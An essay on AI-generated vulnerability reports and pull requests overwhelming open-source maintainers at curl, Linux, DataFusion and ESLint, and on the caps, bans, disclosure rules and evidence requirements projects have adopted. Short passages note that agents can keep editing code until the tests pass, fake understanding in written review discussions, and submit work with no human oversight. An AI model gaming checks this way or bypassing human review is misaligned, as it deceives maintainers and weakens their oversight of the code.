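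In May, more than one report arrived a day, and Stenberg spent nearly all his working time on them. He already worked about 50 hours in a usual week, including late evenings. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described a backlog that "takes a mental toll" and wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He also listed as benefits that every confirmed report led to a repair and that for years nobody had found anything in curl worse than a moderate flaw.

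The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg recalled that within days the maintainers felt relieved and began reviewing features and changes that had been waiting. This is direct evidence that security reports had been taking time from other contributors' work, a problem the posts on Reddit and Hacker News hardly mentioned.

The maintainers had feared a flood of reports when they reopened in August. According to Stenberg's August newsletters, they got seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, and the rate then stayed fairly low. They also received one piece of old-fashioned slop and banned its sender. The month's rest seems to have restored the maintainers' energy, which suggests that the damage to curl's review capacity wasn't permanent. But by October Stenberg was again describing the key maintainers as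 strained and overloaded.

Turning reports away for longer would have been dangerous. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find and report one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. In some circumstances, curl kept using memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could put its own data there. In principle, that data could make curl run the attacker's code. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely because it needed an upload of the right size and a precise arrangement of memory. The team still brought the next release forward by two weeks.

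### Ten reports a day

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* of 24 October that about ten reports arrived each day over a weekend in mid-October and the following days. Even at 1.5 hours per report, the lowest figure from 2025, ten reports would take about 15 hours of work a day.

The curl team responded by keeping only serious and critical flaws private from 26 October and asking people to report lesser ones as public issues on GitHub. Maintainers normally discuss a vulnerability in private until they have a fix, so that attackers don't learn of it first. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team had quickly judged more than 90 percent of past submissions to be less than serious.

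Handling a report takes as much work in public as in private. Stenberg hoped more people would share the work by commenting on reports, checking fixes and helping to write the announcements. The policy is thus meant to enlarge the commons, here the time available to handle reports, instead of limiting the number of reports. It also shifts a small part of the burden to curl's users, since attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fixed version is released.

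The curl team couldn't refuse to deal with minor vulnerabilities. Each confirmed vulnerability gets an entry in CVE, an international catalogue of security flaws. If the maintainers declined to list a real one, the reporter could appeal and someone else would list it. Instead, the team became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability and began treating far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

Pull requests had also started to cause trouble. In the slides of 6 October, Stenberg still described the flood as confined to vulnerability reports, but less than three weeks later he wrote that AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply over the past month or so. Their quality was uneven, and he suspected that some contributors pasted in long generated explanations because they didn't understand their own changes. The team now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether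 or not they use AI.

That cap works against one person who uses an agent to open many pull requests, but it does less against many people who each open one or two. In the Namur researchers' collection of pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, the typical author had sent only one, so a limit of two would have stopped few of them. The cap does give contributors a reason to finish one change before starting the next, which was Stenberg's stated purpose.

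In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanner, which checks important open-source projects for security flaws. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
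| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but overstated the importance of most of them. Curl's stricter standard explains some of the disagreement, since a flaw that counted as a vulnerability in spring might count as an ordinary bug in November. The suggested repair for the one completely wrong claim would have created the vulnerability that the claim warned about.

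Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing, and the team hadn't begun on another 23 that the scanner had classed as ordinary. Most of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. Stenberg thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. The project can withdraw because it asked for the scan, but it has no such arrangement with the many strangers who run similar tools.

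### The same bugs from the same tools

The maintainers of the Linux kernel have a related problem with duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that AI reports had made its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) still describes Torvalds as something of a fan of the technology.

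Each of these reports may be correct, and the first may be valuable. But if ten people report the same bug, the project still gets only one fix, and someone has to read the other nine reports far enough to recognise them as duplicates. None of the ten has behaved badly, since they can't see each other's reports on a private list and each may think it irresponsible to keep quiet.

This case is probably the closest to Hardin's pasture. The reporters are sincere, many of them presumably use Linux, and together they take up far more of the maintainers' attention than their discoveries require. A fairly simple partial remedy is to let people see what others have already reported. Linux has moved handling of such reports to a public system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, and Torvalds called keeping them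 on the private list a waste of everyone's time. Publishing the reports won't prevent duplicates that arrive within the same hour, and it lets attackers see vulnerabilities early, as curl's policy does.

### Accurate reports and the word "slop"

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) responds to people who object to AI and have told him to deal with the flood of reports by ignoring the slop. He says that the reports are typically accurate, and that real vulnerabilities put users at risk whoever or whatever found them. He and a few others also sell support for curl, so they have a contractual duty to keep it secure. All of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent, so ignoring reports that involved AI would mean ignoring all of them.

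Stenberg says these critics call anything AI helped to make "slop", while he reserves the word for content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad. He does object to the reports' length, and mentioned one of 736 lines in his newsletter in December 2025. Under the project's vulnerability disclosure policy, reporters should not "lazily paste massive, AI-generated explanations". He wants a person to write a short first paragraph explaining the problem and the harm it can do. He thinks anyone who can't write it doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

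It seems best to call only the padding slop, because a maintainer would lose nothing if it disappeared, while curl's users would be worse off without the finding.

A report can be technically accurate and still be of no use. Earlier in 2026, about 43 percent of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs, and in April 15 or 16 percent were confirmed vulnerabilities. That leaves roughly two reports in five that identified neither a bug nor a vulnerability. Some of those were probably duplicates, and others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about.

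Many of the accurate reports may also take more work than they are worth, which would make them extractive in Eghbal's sense. A correct report can concern a combination of options that nobody will ever use, and AI tools can produce many such reports. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security: a scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reading them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000. The half hour is an assumption, but even at three minutes each, reading the findings would cost 40 times as much as the scan.

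A project gains by blocking every worthless report it can identify, but if it blocks useful ones, its users lose the repairs. To handle the useful reports, it needs more people or a way to take the most serious first. Everyone who runs curl benefits from those repairs, including companies that pay nothing towards its maintenance. Stenberg would like more of these companies to buy support contracts so that the project could hire developers. The team kept serving paying customers during the July pause, which should have encouraged worried companies to sign up, but none did. curl's present shortage of reviewers is therefore at least partly a shortage of money, which is easy to overlook when the commons argument puts the focus on people who send too many reports.

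### The case that better models will solve it

curl's record gives some reason to think that the trouble will pass. Invented flaws went from a daily nuisance to a rarity in a few months, and the most plausible explanation is that the tools got better. The tools have taken over part of the reporters' work too. A reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault so that the team can see it happen, used to be hard to make, and Stenberg says that it now takes "a prompt or two". Some of the scanner's 45 claims came with a patch that was almost exactly right.

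The supply of old bugs may also run low. Most of the vulnerabilities found in 2026 had been in the code for some time, and fixing them leaves fewer old ones to find. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of random input until it fails, found many bugs at first and fewer later. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that AI reports could level off in the same way within a few years. If AI also checks new code before anyone merges it, fewer new bugs will replace the old ones. Stenberg is less sure, because the tools keep improving and each repair or new feature can introduce another flaw.

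*What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) gives the most encouraging account of pull requests. SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old library for building terminals, the windows in which people type commands to a computer. De Icaza estimates that about 80 percent of its pull requests now involve AI. Early AI changes, which de Icaza mostly found by browsing other people's copies of the project, hid symptoms without fixing the underlying fault. Over the past year, the contributions have become roughly right. Users who would once have sent only a complaint now include a proposed fix.

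De Icaza now starts by having Claude and ChatGPT each review these requests, instead of reading them line by line. They routinely find design flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. De Icaza then tells the contributor what to fix, or finishes the work if the contributor has disappeared and the bug matters. A poor first version is now less of a burden because an agent does most of the checking and can do much of the repair.

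The last step in the argument is to stop reading most code. The Decoder notes that the AI developer Andrej Karpathy has called humans the bottleneck in AI-assisted research. If agents can write, test, review and repair code more reliably than people, a person who reads every line causes delay and may not make the code safer. curl's history gives this some support, because people wrote and reviewed the code with the memory fault, and a researcher with an AI scanner found the fault.

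### The part that people still do

The main reply is that some of each review will be left for a person as long as a person has to approve the result. Let *N* be the number of submissions, *h* the time that a person must spend on each, *m* the time for the work that AI can speed up, and *s* how many times faster AI makes that work. The total review time is

*T* = *N*(*h* + *m*/*s*)

Suppose a review takes an hour, including 10 minutes to decide whether the project wants the change and will take responsibility for it. If AI did the rest instantly, each review would still take 10 minutes, so maintainers would spend more time on review than they do now if submissions grew more than sixfold. Vulnerability reports to curl rose from about two a week in early 2025 to about ten a day in October 2026, a 35-fold increase, although that surge may not last.

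Better AI can lower *h* as people come to trust it with more decisions, but curl's maintainers have found that it still has trouble telling a bug from a vulnerability, which is the decision they most need help with. They already use AI reviewers and analysers, so a refusal to try the tools doesn't explain their overload. Faster repair would save them less time than one might expect, because assessing a report usually takes longer than fixing the fault.

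A project could reduce *h* to zero by letting agents approve changes. An agent that accepted all of the scanner's advice in November would have put a new vulnerability into curl. One bad claim in 45 may be a better record than many human reviewers have, and another agent might have caught the error. But most maintainers of a tool with 30 billion copies would probably want more evidence before they stopped reviewing changes themselves.

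AI has so far worsened the shortage of reviewers at Apache DataFusion, a library for querying large amounts of data. Lamb (2026) writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that the project can now generate far more code than it can review. Some contributors sent more than ten pull requests in a day, until the maintainers limited how many each person could have open. Contributors often answer Lamb's comments within minutes with what look like unedited AI replies, so going through a contributor only adds work.

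This also affects established contributors, who often wait weeks for Lamb to reply. Larger improvements to the software are progressing more slowly than Lamb would like. Lamb accepts part of the blame, for starting too many things at once. Even so, this is one of the clearest accounts of the harm the commons argument predicts, where one group's submissions leave a reviewer less time for everyone else's.

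Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. Now Lamb gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that another contributor has already approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb admits this makes it hard for beginners to build a record, but expects motivated ones to manage it.

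Despite their different moods, Lamb and de Icaza both value contributors who use the software and have run into a real problem, and both are annoyed by people who paste a reviewer's comments into a chatbot. De Icaza thinks most requests to SwiftTerm come from users with real problems, while Lamb gets far too many from people who can't explain what problem they are solving. The two projects may attract different people, or they may just receive different numbers of requests; de Icaza doesn't say how many he gets. He also pays for the AI reviews, and concedes that a few overstretched maintainers would find it hard to do the same on a larger scale.

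The curl case disproves the claims that invented security reports are a permanent result of AI and that a project's troubles end once the reports are accurate. It is much harder to tell from curl alone what caused a change, because its bounty, its reporting site and the available models all changed within a few weeks. The four projects also can't show how common such overload is, because they are well known and their maintainers had something to say. The 27 projects in Stenberg's poll make it less likely that curl is unusual, but maintainers who weren't overloaded had little reason to answer.

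## Rules that projects and platforms have adopted

People who share a resource can sustain it for centuries if they make and enforce their own rules. Ostrom described many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined violators kept half of each fine.

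Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. Baltes and colleagues turn each into a proposal for software projects, using the example of a contributor who fixes a bug with AI's help. Suppose the date library has a bug that turns 29 February into 1 March, and the contributor is a user whose calendar it affected.

### Eight principles and one bug fix

Long-lived commons had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use them. Baltes and colleagues would set the boundary by contribution instead of by person, with each project stating what evidence it needs before anyone starts a review. For pull requests, they suggest a form that asks contributors which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the result. The calendar user would read the diff, explain what the library should do with 29 February, and supply a regression test,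 which fails if the bug comes back. Someone who only reported the bug would supply a test case or a small demonstration. Handwritten code would need the same evidence, because nobody can verify what people say about their use of AI.

An evidence rule departs considerably from Ostrom's principle. It admits any stranger who does the work, whereas Törbel kept all outsiders off its pasture.

Rules also have to suit local conditions. A documentation fix may need only a one-sentence explanation, but a change to login code needs tests and a detailed explanation. When reviewers are short of time, every code change should come with both. Baltes and colleagues want team leads to track review times, rounds of review and later bugs for the whole project. They warn against judging individuals by these figures, because developers would then work to improve the figures instead of the software.

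In Ostrom's successful cases, most people who had to follow a rule could help change it. The villagers of Törbel, for example, made rules that restricted their own cows. Under the same principle, contributors and reviewers would agree on the evidence requirements together, write them down, and propose changes when the rules missed defects or overloaded reviewers. This should work well in a company. In an open-source project, the strangers who cause much of the trouble are unlikely to join the discussion, so the regulars would mostly be making rules for people who aren't there.

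Communities also need to monitor what people do. Software can do some of this with little effort by running the calendar user's new test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the repaired code, where it should pass. A test that passes on both doesn't detect the bug. Mutation testing goes further by adding small deliberate errors to the program and counting how many the tests catch. These checks matter because an AI-written test can share the mistaken assumptions of the code it tests. Baltes and colleagues would also use AI for jobs whose results a reviewer can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports. They would let it close reports on its own only after the project has measured its error rate.

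Penalties should start small. If the calendar user forgot the test, the maintainer would send the fix back and ask for it. Someone who repeatedly broke the rules, for instance by lying about AI use, would face a limit on open pull requests or lose any right to merge code.

Projects should also have a way to settle disputes. A reviewer who couldn't understand the new leap-year calculation could ask the contributor for a walkthrough of the changed lines and how the test shows that they work. If that didn't help, the reviewer could reject the fix, and the contributor could appeal to a designated maintainer or team lead. The date library has only one maintainer, though, so the appeal would go to the person who had just rejected the fix.

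The communities Ostrom studied lasted longer when outside authorities respected their right to organise. Baltes and colleagues therefore ask hosting sites to give maintainers control over incoming contributions, and companies to make their developers follow the rules of the projects they contribute to. They also recommend that managers let teams decide how to use AI, set aside working time for reviews and give credit for them. Junior developers should have time to review code alongside experienced colleagues. Teachers should decide which assignments allow AI and use oral exams or live coding to test whether students can find defects in code they didn't write.

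Larger commons usually have several layers of organisation. No single project can change how an agent presents its pull requests or how an employer rewards its staff, so projects would take their measurements to toolmakers and employers. Software foundations could collect these measurements across projects, with money from companies and public funders. Baltes and colleagues also ask toolmakers to link the record of an agent's session to the resulting pull request automatically. The tool Entire CLI already stores such records with the code, but they miss anything a developer pastes in from a chatbot.

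Baltes and colleagues did not test the proposals, and they ask projects that adopt them to measure review effort and defects before and after.

### What written policies say

Most projects with a written AI policy allow AI-assisted code. For *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found a policy in 245, about one in eight. They added 36 policies from well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 15 percent forbid it. Two-thirds require a person to understand, test or review the work.

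More policies ban AI from comments, discussions or reviews (78) than from code (42). The maintainers of the database DuckDB accept generated code but may hide comments they believe AI wrote. Restricting AI in conversation fits the complaint from de Icaza and Lamb about contributors who answer a reviewer by pasting in a chatbot's reply.

Hora and colleagues also counted what the policies threaten or require in response to slop. One policy can include several measures.

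| Measure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | The database rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
| Ban or block the sender | 39 | OBS Studio, a program for recording video, may ban people for low-effort AI submissions |
| Forbid autonomous agents | 26 | The code editor Zed accepts no contributions from them |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | Mypy, a type checker for Python, closes new contributors' requests if AI wrote most of the code |
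| Require approval in advance | 6 | Docusaurus, a documentation tool, requires approval for significant changes |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | llama.cpp, which runs language models, asks unsupervised agents to take it off their list of targets |
| Label the request | 4 | The testing tool Vitest labels fully automated requests and closes them after three days unless a person replies |
| Limit the number of requests | 3 | The coding agent Kilo Code allows three at a time |
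| Stop accepting requests | 3 | PocketBase, a small database server, accepts them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the sender | 3 | The terminal program Ghostty has a public list of offenders |

Most of these policies are harsher than the graduated penalties that Baltes and colleagues recommend. Reviewers can close a contribution in a few seconds, but requesting evidence and reading a second version takes longer. Some projects do increase the penalty in steps. The JavaScript toolkit oxc, for example, closes unreviewed AI content immediately but bans only people who keep sending it.

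The counts probably understate how common limits on outsiders are, because a maintainer can set these limits in GitHub's menus without mentioning them in a policy. The search also missed projects that closed to outsiders without mentioning AI.

Policies of this kind are new. In a wider search of 10,000 projects, Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. An earlier study of 118 policies found 78 percent permissive, compared with 83 percent in the larger collection, but the two samples covered different projects, so the rise doesn't show that maintainers are relaxing their rules. At least one team did relax its rules when the developers of NetBox, which keeps records of computer networks, replaced their ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

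### Caps and closed projects

GitHub added several ways to limit contributions from outsiders in 2026. In February, it let projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change the code (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it introduced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts don't count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Later that month, GitHub extended the collaborators-only option to issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). In August, it let organisations manage the cap for all their projects in one place (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

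A cap limits how many requests a person can have open at once, not how many they can send over time. With a cap of *c* and an average of *t* days before a request closes, one account can send at most *c*/*t* a day. If requests close within six hours, about the median for the marked slop in the Namur collection, someone with a cap of two could still send eight a day. If reviews take three weeks, a careful contributor with the same cap can send only two every three weeks. The cap is therefore most restrictive when reviews are slow, which protects tired reviewers but also delays good contributors.

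It also does little about people who send a single request to each of many projects. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges this and mentions work on controls that would apply across projects.

Some maintainers have closed their projects to outside code altogether. In January 2026, Steve Ruiz began automatically closing all outside pull requests to tldraw, a drawing tool, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes projects that have closed while their own maintainers heavily use coding agents. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests but still welcomes bug reports, testing and technical discussion. Symfony Language Tools accepts descriptions of problems, and its maintainers use agents to solve them.

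These maintainers object to the work of reviewing, whether or not AI wrote the code. Once a maintainer understands a problem, directing an agent to fix it may take less time than checking a stranger's fix. Suppose the maintainer of the date library needs 20 minutes to fix and test the February bug with an agent, and 40 minutes to review the calendar user's version. The user's report saves the maintainer from finding the bug, but using the submitted code would take 20 minutes longer than fixing the bug without it. By this reasoning, even excellent pull requests can be extractive in Eghbal's sense. Robles and German call the result a stewardship community, in which a small group writes the code and everyone else can still influence what that group writes.

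### Disclosure and proof of testing

Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied require contributors to disclose their use of AI, usually in the pull request description. There is no common standard for what to disclose. Some projects want the name of the tool, and others want an estimate of how much of the work it did. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, tell contributors to remove any tag that names an AI tool as co-author. Linux dropped its requirement to name the model because the developers didn't want to advertise proprietary software.

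Godot's policy treats changes of fewer than 15 lines as trivial unless there is reason to think otherwise. The median slop request in the Namur collection, at 37 lines, would exceed that threshold.

Disclosure can show reviewers where to look when a contributor is honest, but it does little to stop slop, as curl's maintainers found when they tried it. Contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it risks having the request closed sooner and hiding it may go unnoticed. The developers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promise no penalty for using AI but reject requests when they suspect that the sender has hidden it, a suspicion that an innocent contributor can't easily disprove.

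Proof that the code works is more useful to a reviewer. FreeCAD's *Rules regarding AI generated patches* prohibits raw AI output and requires contributors to review and validate the result. One policy revision that Hora and colleagues collected is summarized as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission", which is close to what Baltes and colleagues propose.

Automated tests can do some of the checking before a maintainer gets involved. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, cites curl, where a pull request had to pass about 200 automated jobs before anyone needed to review it. In January Stenberg said that pull requests weren't a problem, but these checks didn't prevent the autumn surge in AI-assisted ones. The checks had presumably stopped code that didn't run, but agents can now run the tests themselves and keep editing until the code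 passes.

### Vouching, invitations and bans

Ghostty requires a maintainer to vouch for each new contributor before that person can open a pull request. After that, the contributor can open more without further approval. OpenAI's Codex project accepts outside code by invitation only. These rules spare maintainers from opening strangers' code, but someone still has to decide whom to trust, usually based on what the person has written in issues and discussions.

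GitHub has automated part of this decision. Since 28 October, according to Chiang, maintainers can exempt an account from the cap once it reaches a certain age or has had a certain number of pull requests merged in the project. A patient contributor could qualify by getting a few trivial corrections merged. People in the discussions that Afroz and colleagues studied warned that some contributors were already building realistic profiles to prepare for attacks.

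Chiang objects to treating limits on submissions from strangers as a security measure, because the xz backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool, came from an account that the project already trusted. Such limits can reduce the number of submissions, but they give no protection against a trusted contributor. Chiang would rather see more people review code, and would like projects to recognise reviewing as a contribution.

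Outright bans are less common. The video downloader yt-dlp and the programming language Zig prohibit all AI-generated contributions. Chiang reports that on 20 November, 24 of the 221 projects listed on a website that tracks AI policies banned such contributions.

A ban is simple to state, and it spares maintainers from arguing about how much AI is too much. It also turns away good work, because the people who obey it will include careful ones who would have tested their AI-assisted fixes. Careless people can remove the obvious signs of AI use and submit anyway. If nine in ten careful AI users obey the ban but only half of the careless ones do, the remaining AI-assisted submissions will be worse on average than before. There will also be fewer of them, which may be all an overloaded maintainer wants.

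The developers of rust-analyzer, which analyzes Rust code for code editors, allow AI but require that a person understand the result, and they forbid autonomous agents from opening pull requests. Rust's compiler team has moved to let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright, without having to prove that AI wrote them.

### ESLint stops paying contributors

The ESLint project, which maintains a tool that finds likely mistakes in JavaScript code, began paying outsiders in 2022 for useful contributions, including code, documentation and answers to questions. By the end of 2025 it had paid out $51,180, almost half of it that year, according to ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026).

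When AI-generated pull requests became common in 2025, the ESLint team decided not to pay for them, because it wanted to reward people who had taken the time to learn about the project. The team then had to identify which requests were AI-generated. It asked contributors to disclose AI use, but only some did. It also examined requests more closely, but this became harder as the models improved. Other people began accusing contributors, in comments and private messages, of using AI, and some searched the monthly payment reports for suspects.

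The ESLint team ended the payments on 13 November 2026 because it was tired of trying to work out who had used AI. Expense wasn't the reason, and the team still welcomed AI-assisted work. The curl team had stopped its bounty to discourage invented reports, whereas ESLint's burden came largely from its own rule about whom to pay.

ESLint's *AI policy* says the team will consider AI-generated pull requests only for issues it has already accepted, and will close the rest without review. This protects reviewers from unwanted features, but the team again has to know which requests AI wrote. Requiring an accepted issue for every substantial pull request would remove that need, though it would also delay people who write code by hand.

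### What practitioners say they would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how they respond to AI-generated contributions and identified 11 remedies. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they would be to adopt each one. They recruited these respondents through their own contacts and by emailing people who worked on the 294 projects in their earlier analysis. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" and the effort each remedy requires, which the researchers rated from the interviews.

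| Remedy | Would adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated checks | 73% | Low |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | 71% | Low |
| Verify that contributors understand their submission | 67% | Medium |
| Require disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Ask for plans or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | 60% | Medium |
| Flag risky submissions by account age, size and similar signs | 58% | Medium |
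| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
| Verify identity or require endorsement | 39% | High |
| Rotate triage (the first sorting of submissions) or share it with the community | 34% | High |

Fewer than half of the respondents would adopt any of the high-effort remedies, while a clear majority would adopt each of the others. This is what one would expect from people short of time, but it doesn't show that the popular remedies work better. Automated checks had the most support, but curl's experience suggests they may not be enough. Disclosure has 63 percent support despite its poor record at curl and ESLint, perhaps because adding a line to a form takes very little work.

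AI reviewers divided people most sharply, with 48 percent likely to use them as a first filter and 39 percent unlikely. Many maintainers already use AI tools to help vet contributions, but a first filter would also decide which contributions a reviewer sees. One interviewed maintainer said that language models are very poor at detecting one another's output. That matters more for a filter that looks for AI-generated code than for one that looks for faults.

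The least popular remedy would spread the reviewing over more people. Chiang also proposes this, and curl hopes to achieve it by discussing minor vulnerabilities in public. It is one of the few remedies in the table that could increase the time available for review. But someone has to find volunteers with enough time and expertise, and most projects were short of them before AI.

### Testimonials without measurements

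The title of GitHub's post on pull request limits implies that the limits have already reduced the noise, but the post gives no figures on their effect. It reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by the time the post was written. These figures show how much activity has grown, but not whether projects with limits receive less slop.

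The post quotes three maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of the agent project AutoGPT says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again, and he expects it to help with the backlog. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says the cap lets the project keep outside contributions at a level its maintainers can handle. Vincent Koc of the agent project OpenClaw is glad to have a ready-made tool after his team had to build its own bots to fight spam.

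Tindle's comment is the most interesting for the commons argument, because the lasting damage would come from reviewers losing their willingness to review. If a cap restores that willingness, it could be worth having even if the number of requests hardly changes. But GitHub chose the quotations to promote its own feature, so it had no reason to quote maintainers who found the cap useless. The quoted maintainers may also have had less than 12 days to judge the cap, since the post lists the restriction on issues as still in development, and GitHub released that restriction 12 days after the cap.

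Measuring the effect of a cap would take care. Maintainers are most likely to set one after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably be better anyway. Some of the blocked requests may also go to other projects. A fair comparison would follow similar projects that adopted the cap at different times. It would count merged work from first-time contributors as well as rejected requests, because counting only rejections would make a project that had driven everyone away look successful.

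GitHub has the records for such a comparison, but outsiders may find it harder to make because maintainers can now archive pull requests. According to GitHub, archiving closes a pull request and removes it from public view. This clears the queue, but it also hides the evidence that researchers at Namur and elsewhere have relied on.

No one has measured the other remedies well either. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether banning people, restricting newcomers or refusing pull requests can serve projects in the long term, and call for research on how these measures affect legitimate contributors.

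### The cost to newcomers

Many maintainers began as strangers who sent a small fix. When existing maintainers reviewed their early mistakes, the newcomers learned how the project worked, and the maintainers saw whether they listened and came back. Robles and German argue that closing a project to outside code removes this route to becoming a maintainer. A small team with good agents may produce more software than before while nobody is learning to take over from the team.

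The damage takes time to appear. Suppose a project loses one of its five maintainers every two years, and one newcomer in 50 becomes a maintainer after three years. The project needs about 25 newcomers a year to replace the maintainers it loses. If it closes to newcomers today, people who have already started can fill the vacancies for three years before the shortage begins. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap", because the rules save time now by cutting off the people who would have shared the work later. Robles and German also expect the consequences to take years to become visible, so there is still little evidence on how serious they will be.

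Invitation and vouching rules still let newcomers contribute, but insiders decide which ones. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, so the next maintainers may resemble the present ones more than they would if anyone could contribute. Under a stewardship model, users with unusual needs can no longer submit code for the features they want. Someone who needs the date library to support an uncommon calendar can only request the feature, and the maintainer may never add it.

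Newcomers already find it harder to contribute than regulars do. *You can contribute if you* (2026) cites research on the technical and social barriers to a first contribution, and the merge rate for one-time contributors fell sharply in 2025. Since April, GitHub's list of pull requests has labeled each contributor's role, so maintainers can see it before they open a pull request (GitHub, 2026). A busy maintainer can use the label to decide which beginners to help, or to skip their pull requests.

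Baltes and colleagues' evidence requirements avoid much of this problem by judging the contribution. A working regression test would be enough to get a stranger's work reviewed, and regular contributors would need one too. But writing the test might take an experienced contributor 30 minutes and a beginner an entire evening, though the beginner would learn something useful. Newcomers would also face extra scrutiny, because the proposal normally reserves walkthroughs for first-time contributors and people whose earlier work had problems.

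Some projects reserve certain tasks for learning. Hora and colleagues found policy revisions that forbid AI on issues labelled as easy and supplied with instructions. A maintainer could fix such an issue in minutes with an agent, so its main value is what a newcomer learns from it. Like other AI bans, the rule depends on honesty, but someone who cheats gives up most of the benefit.

Robles and German don't recommend reopening projects to unlimited pull requests, because the review burden would return. They want maintainers to plan deliberately for their successors. ESLint's payments to outside contributors introduced the team to many people who later joined it and are still there. The team doesn't yet know whether people who contribute through AI will become as committed.

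### Requirements that AI can meet

Requirements can reduce slop by making submissions take longer, by giving reviewers information, or both. Cheap AI removes the first effect. Once an agent can fill in the form, write the explanation and prepare a small program that reproduces the bug, none of these shows that a person spent any effort. People who report flaws in curl can already generate such programs easily. A rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use is weaker still, because anyone can give a false answer in a second, even without an agent.

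A written explanation loses most of its value when the sender generates it with AI. In the earlier example, the project lost 30 minutes on the average submission. A generated explanation that takes five minutes to read and doesn't help raises that loss to 35 minutes.

A test that a machine can check may be useful even if it took no effort to write. Suppose the project automatically confirms that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new. A submission's chance of being worth 5 hours might then rise from 10 to 30 percent, and its review might shorten from an hour to 45 minutes. The project would gain an average of 0.3 × 5 − 0.75 = 0.75 hours per submission, whether a person or an AI wrote the test. The stranger who split the date library's function into nine parts couldn't supply such a test, because the library's behaviour hadn't changed and there was no bug to reproduce.

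But an agent can find real bugs that nobody cares about and supply correct tests for them. The tests can confirm a bug, but a maintainer has to decide whether it is worth fixing. Curl has much the same problem with accurate reports of trivial flaws.

Answers to a maintainer's questions are harder to automate, at least in a live conversation. Afroz and colleagues expect a contributor's understanding to be difficult to fake over a whole discussion, though they want research on how soon agents will learn to do it. Agents may already be able to do it in written discussions like Lamb's, where a polite, accurate answer can come from an agent whose user never read the question. A video call would reveal more, but 15-minute calls with ten strangers would take a maintainer two and a half hours before any code review.

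Rules based on caps, invitations or accepted issues don't depend on evidence from the sender in the same way. An agent can't raise its user's cap or accept its own issue, but it can write the issue that a maintainer has to read and the discussion posts that persuade a maintainer to vouch for its user. Projects that require approval before anyone writes code may therefore receive fewer bad pull requests but more bad proposals. This could still save maintainers a good deal of time, because proposals are usually shorter than code.
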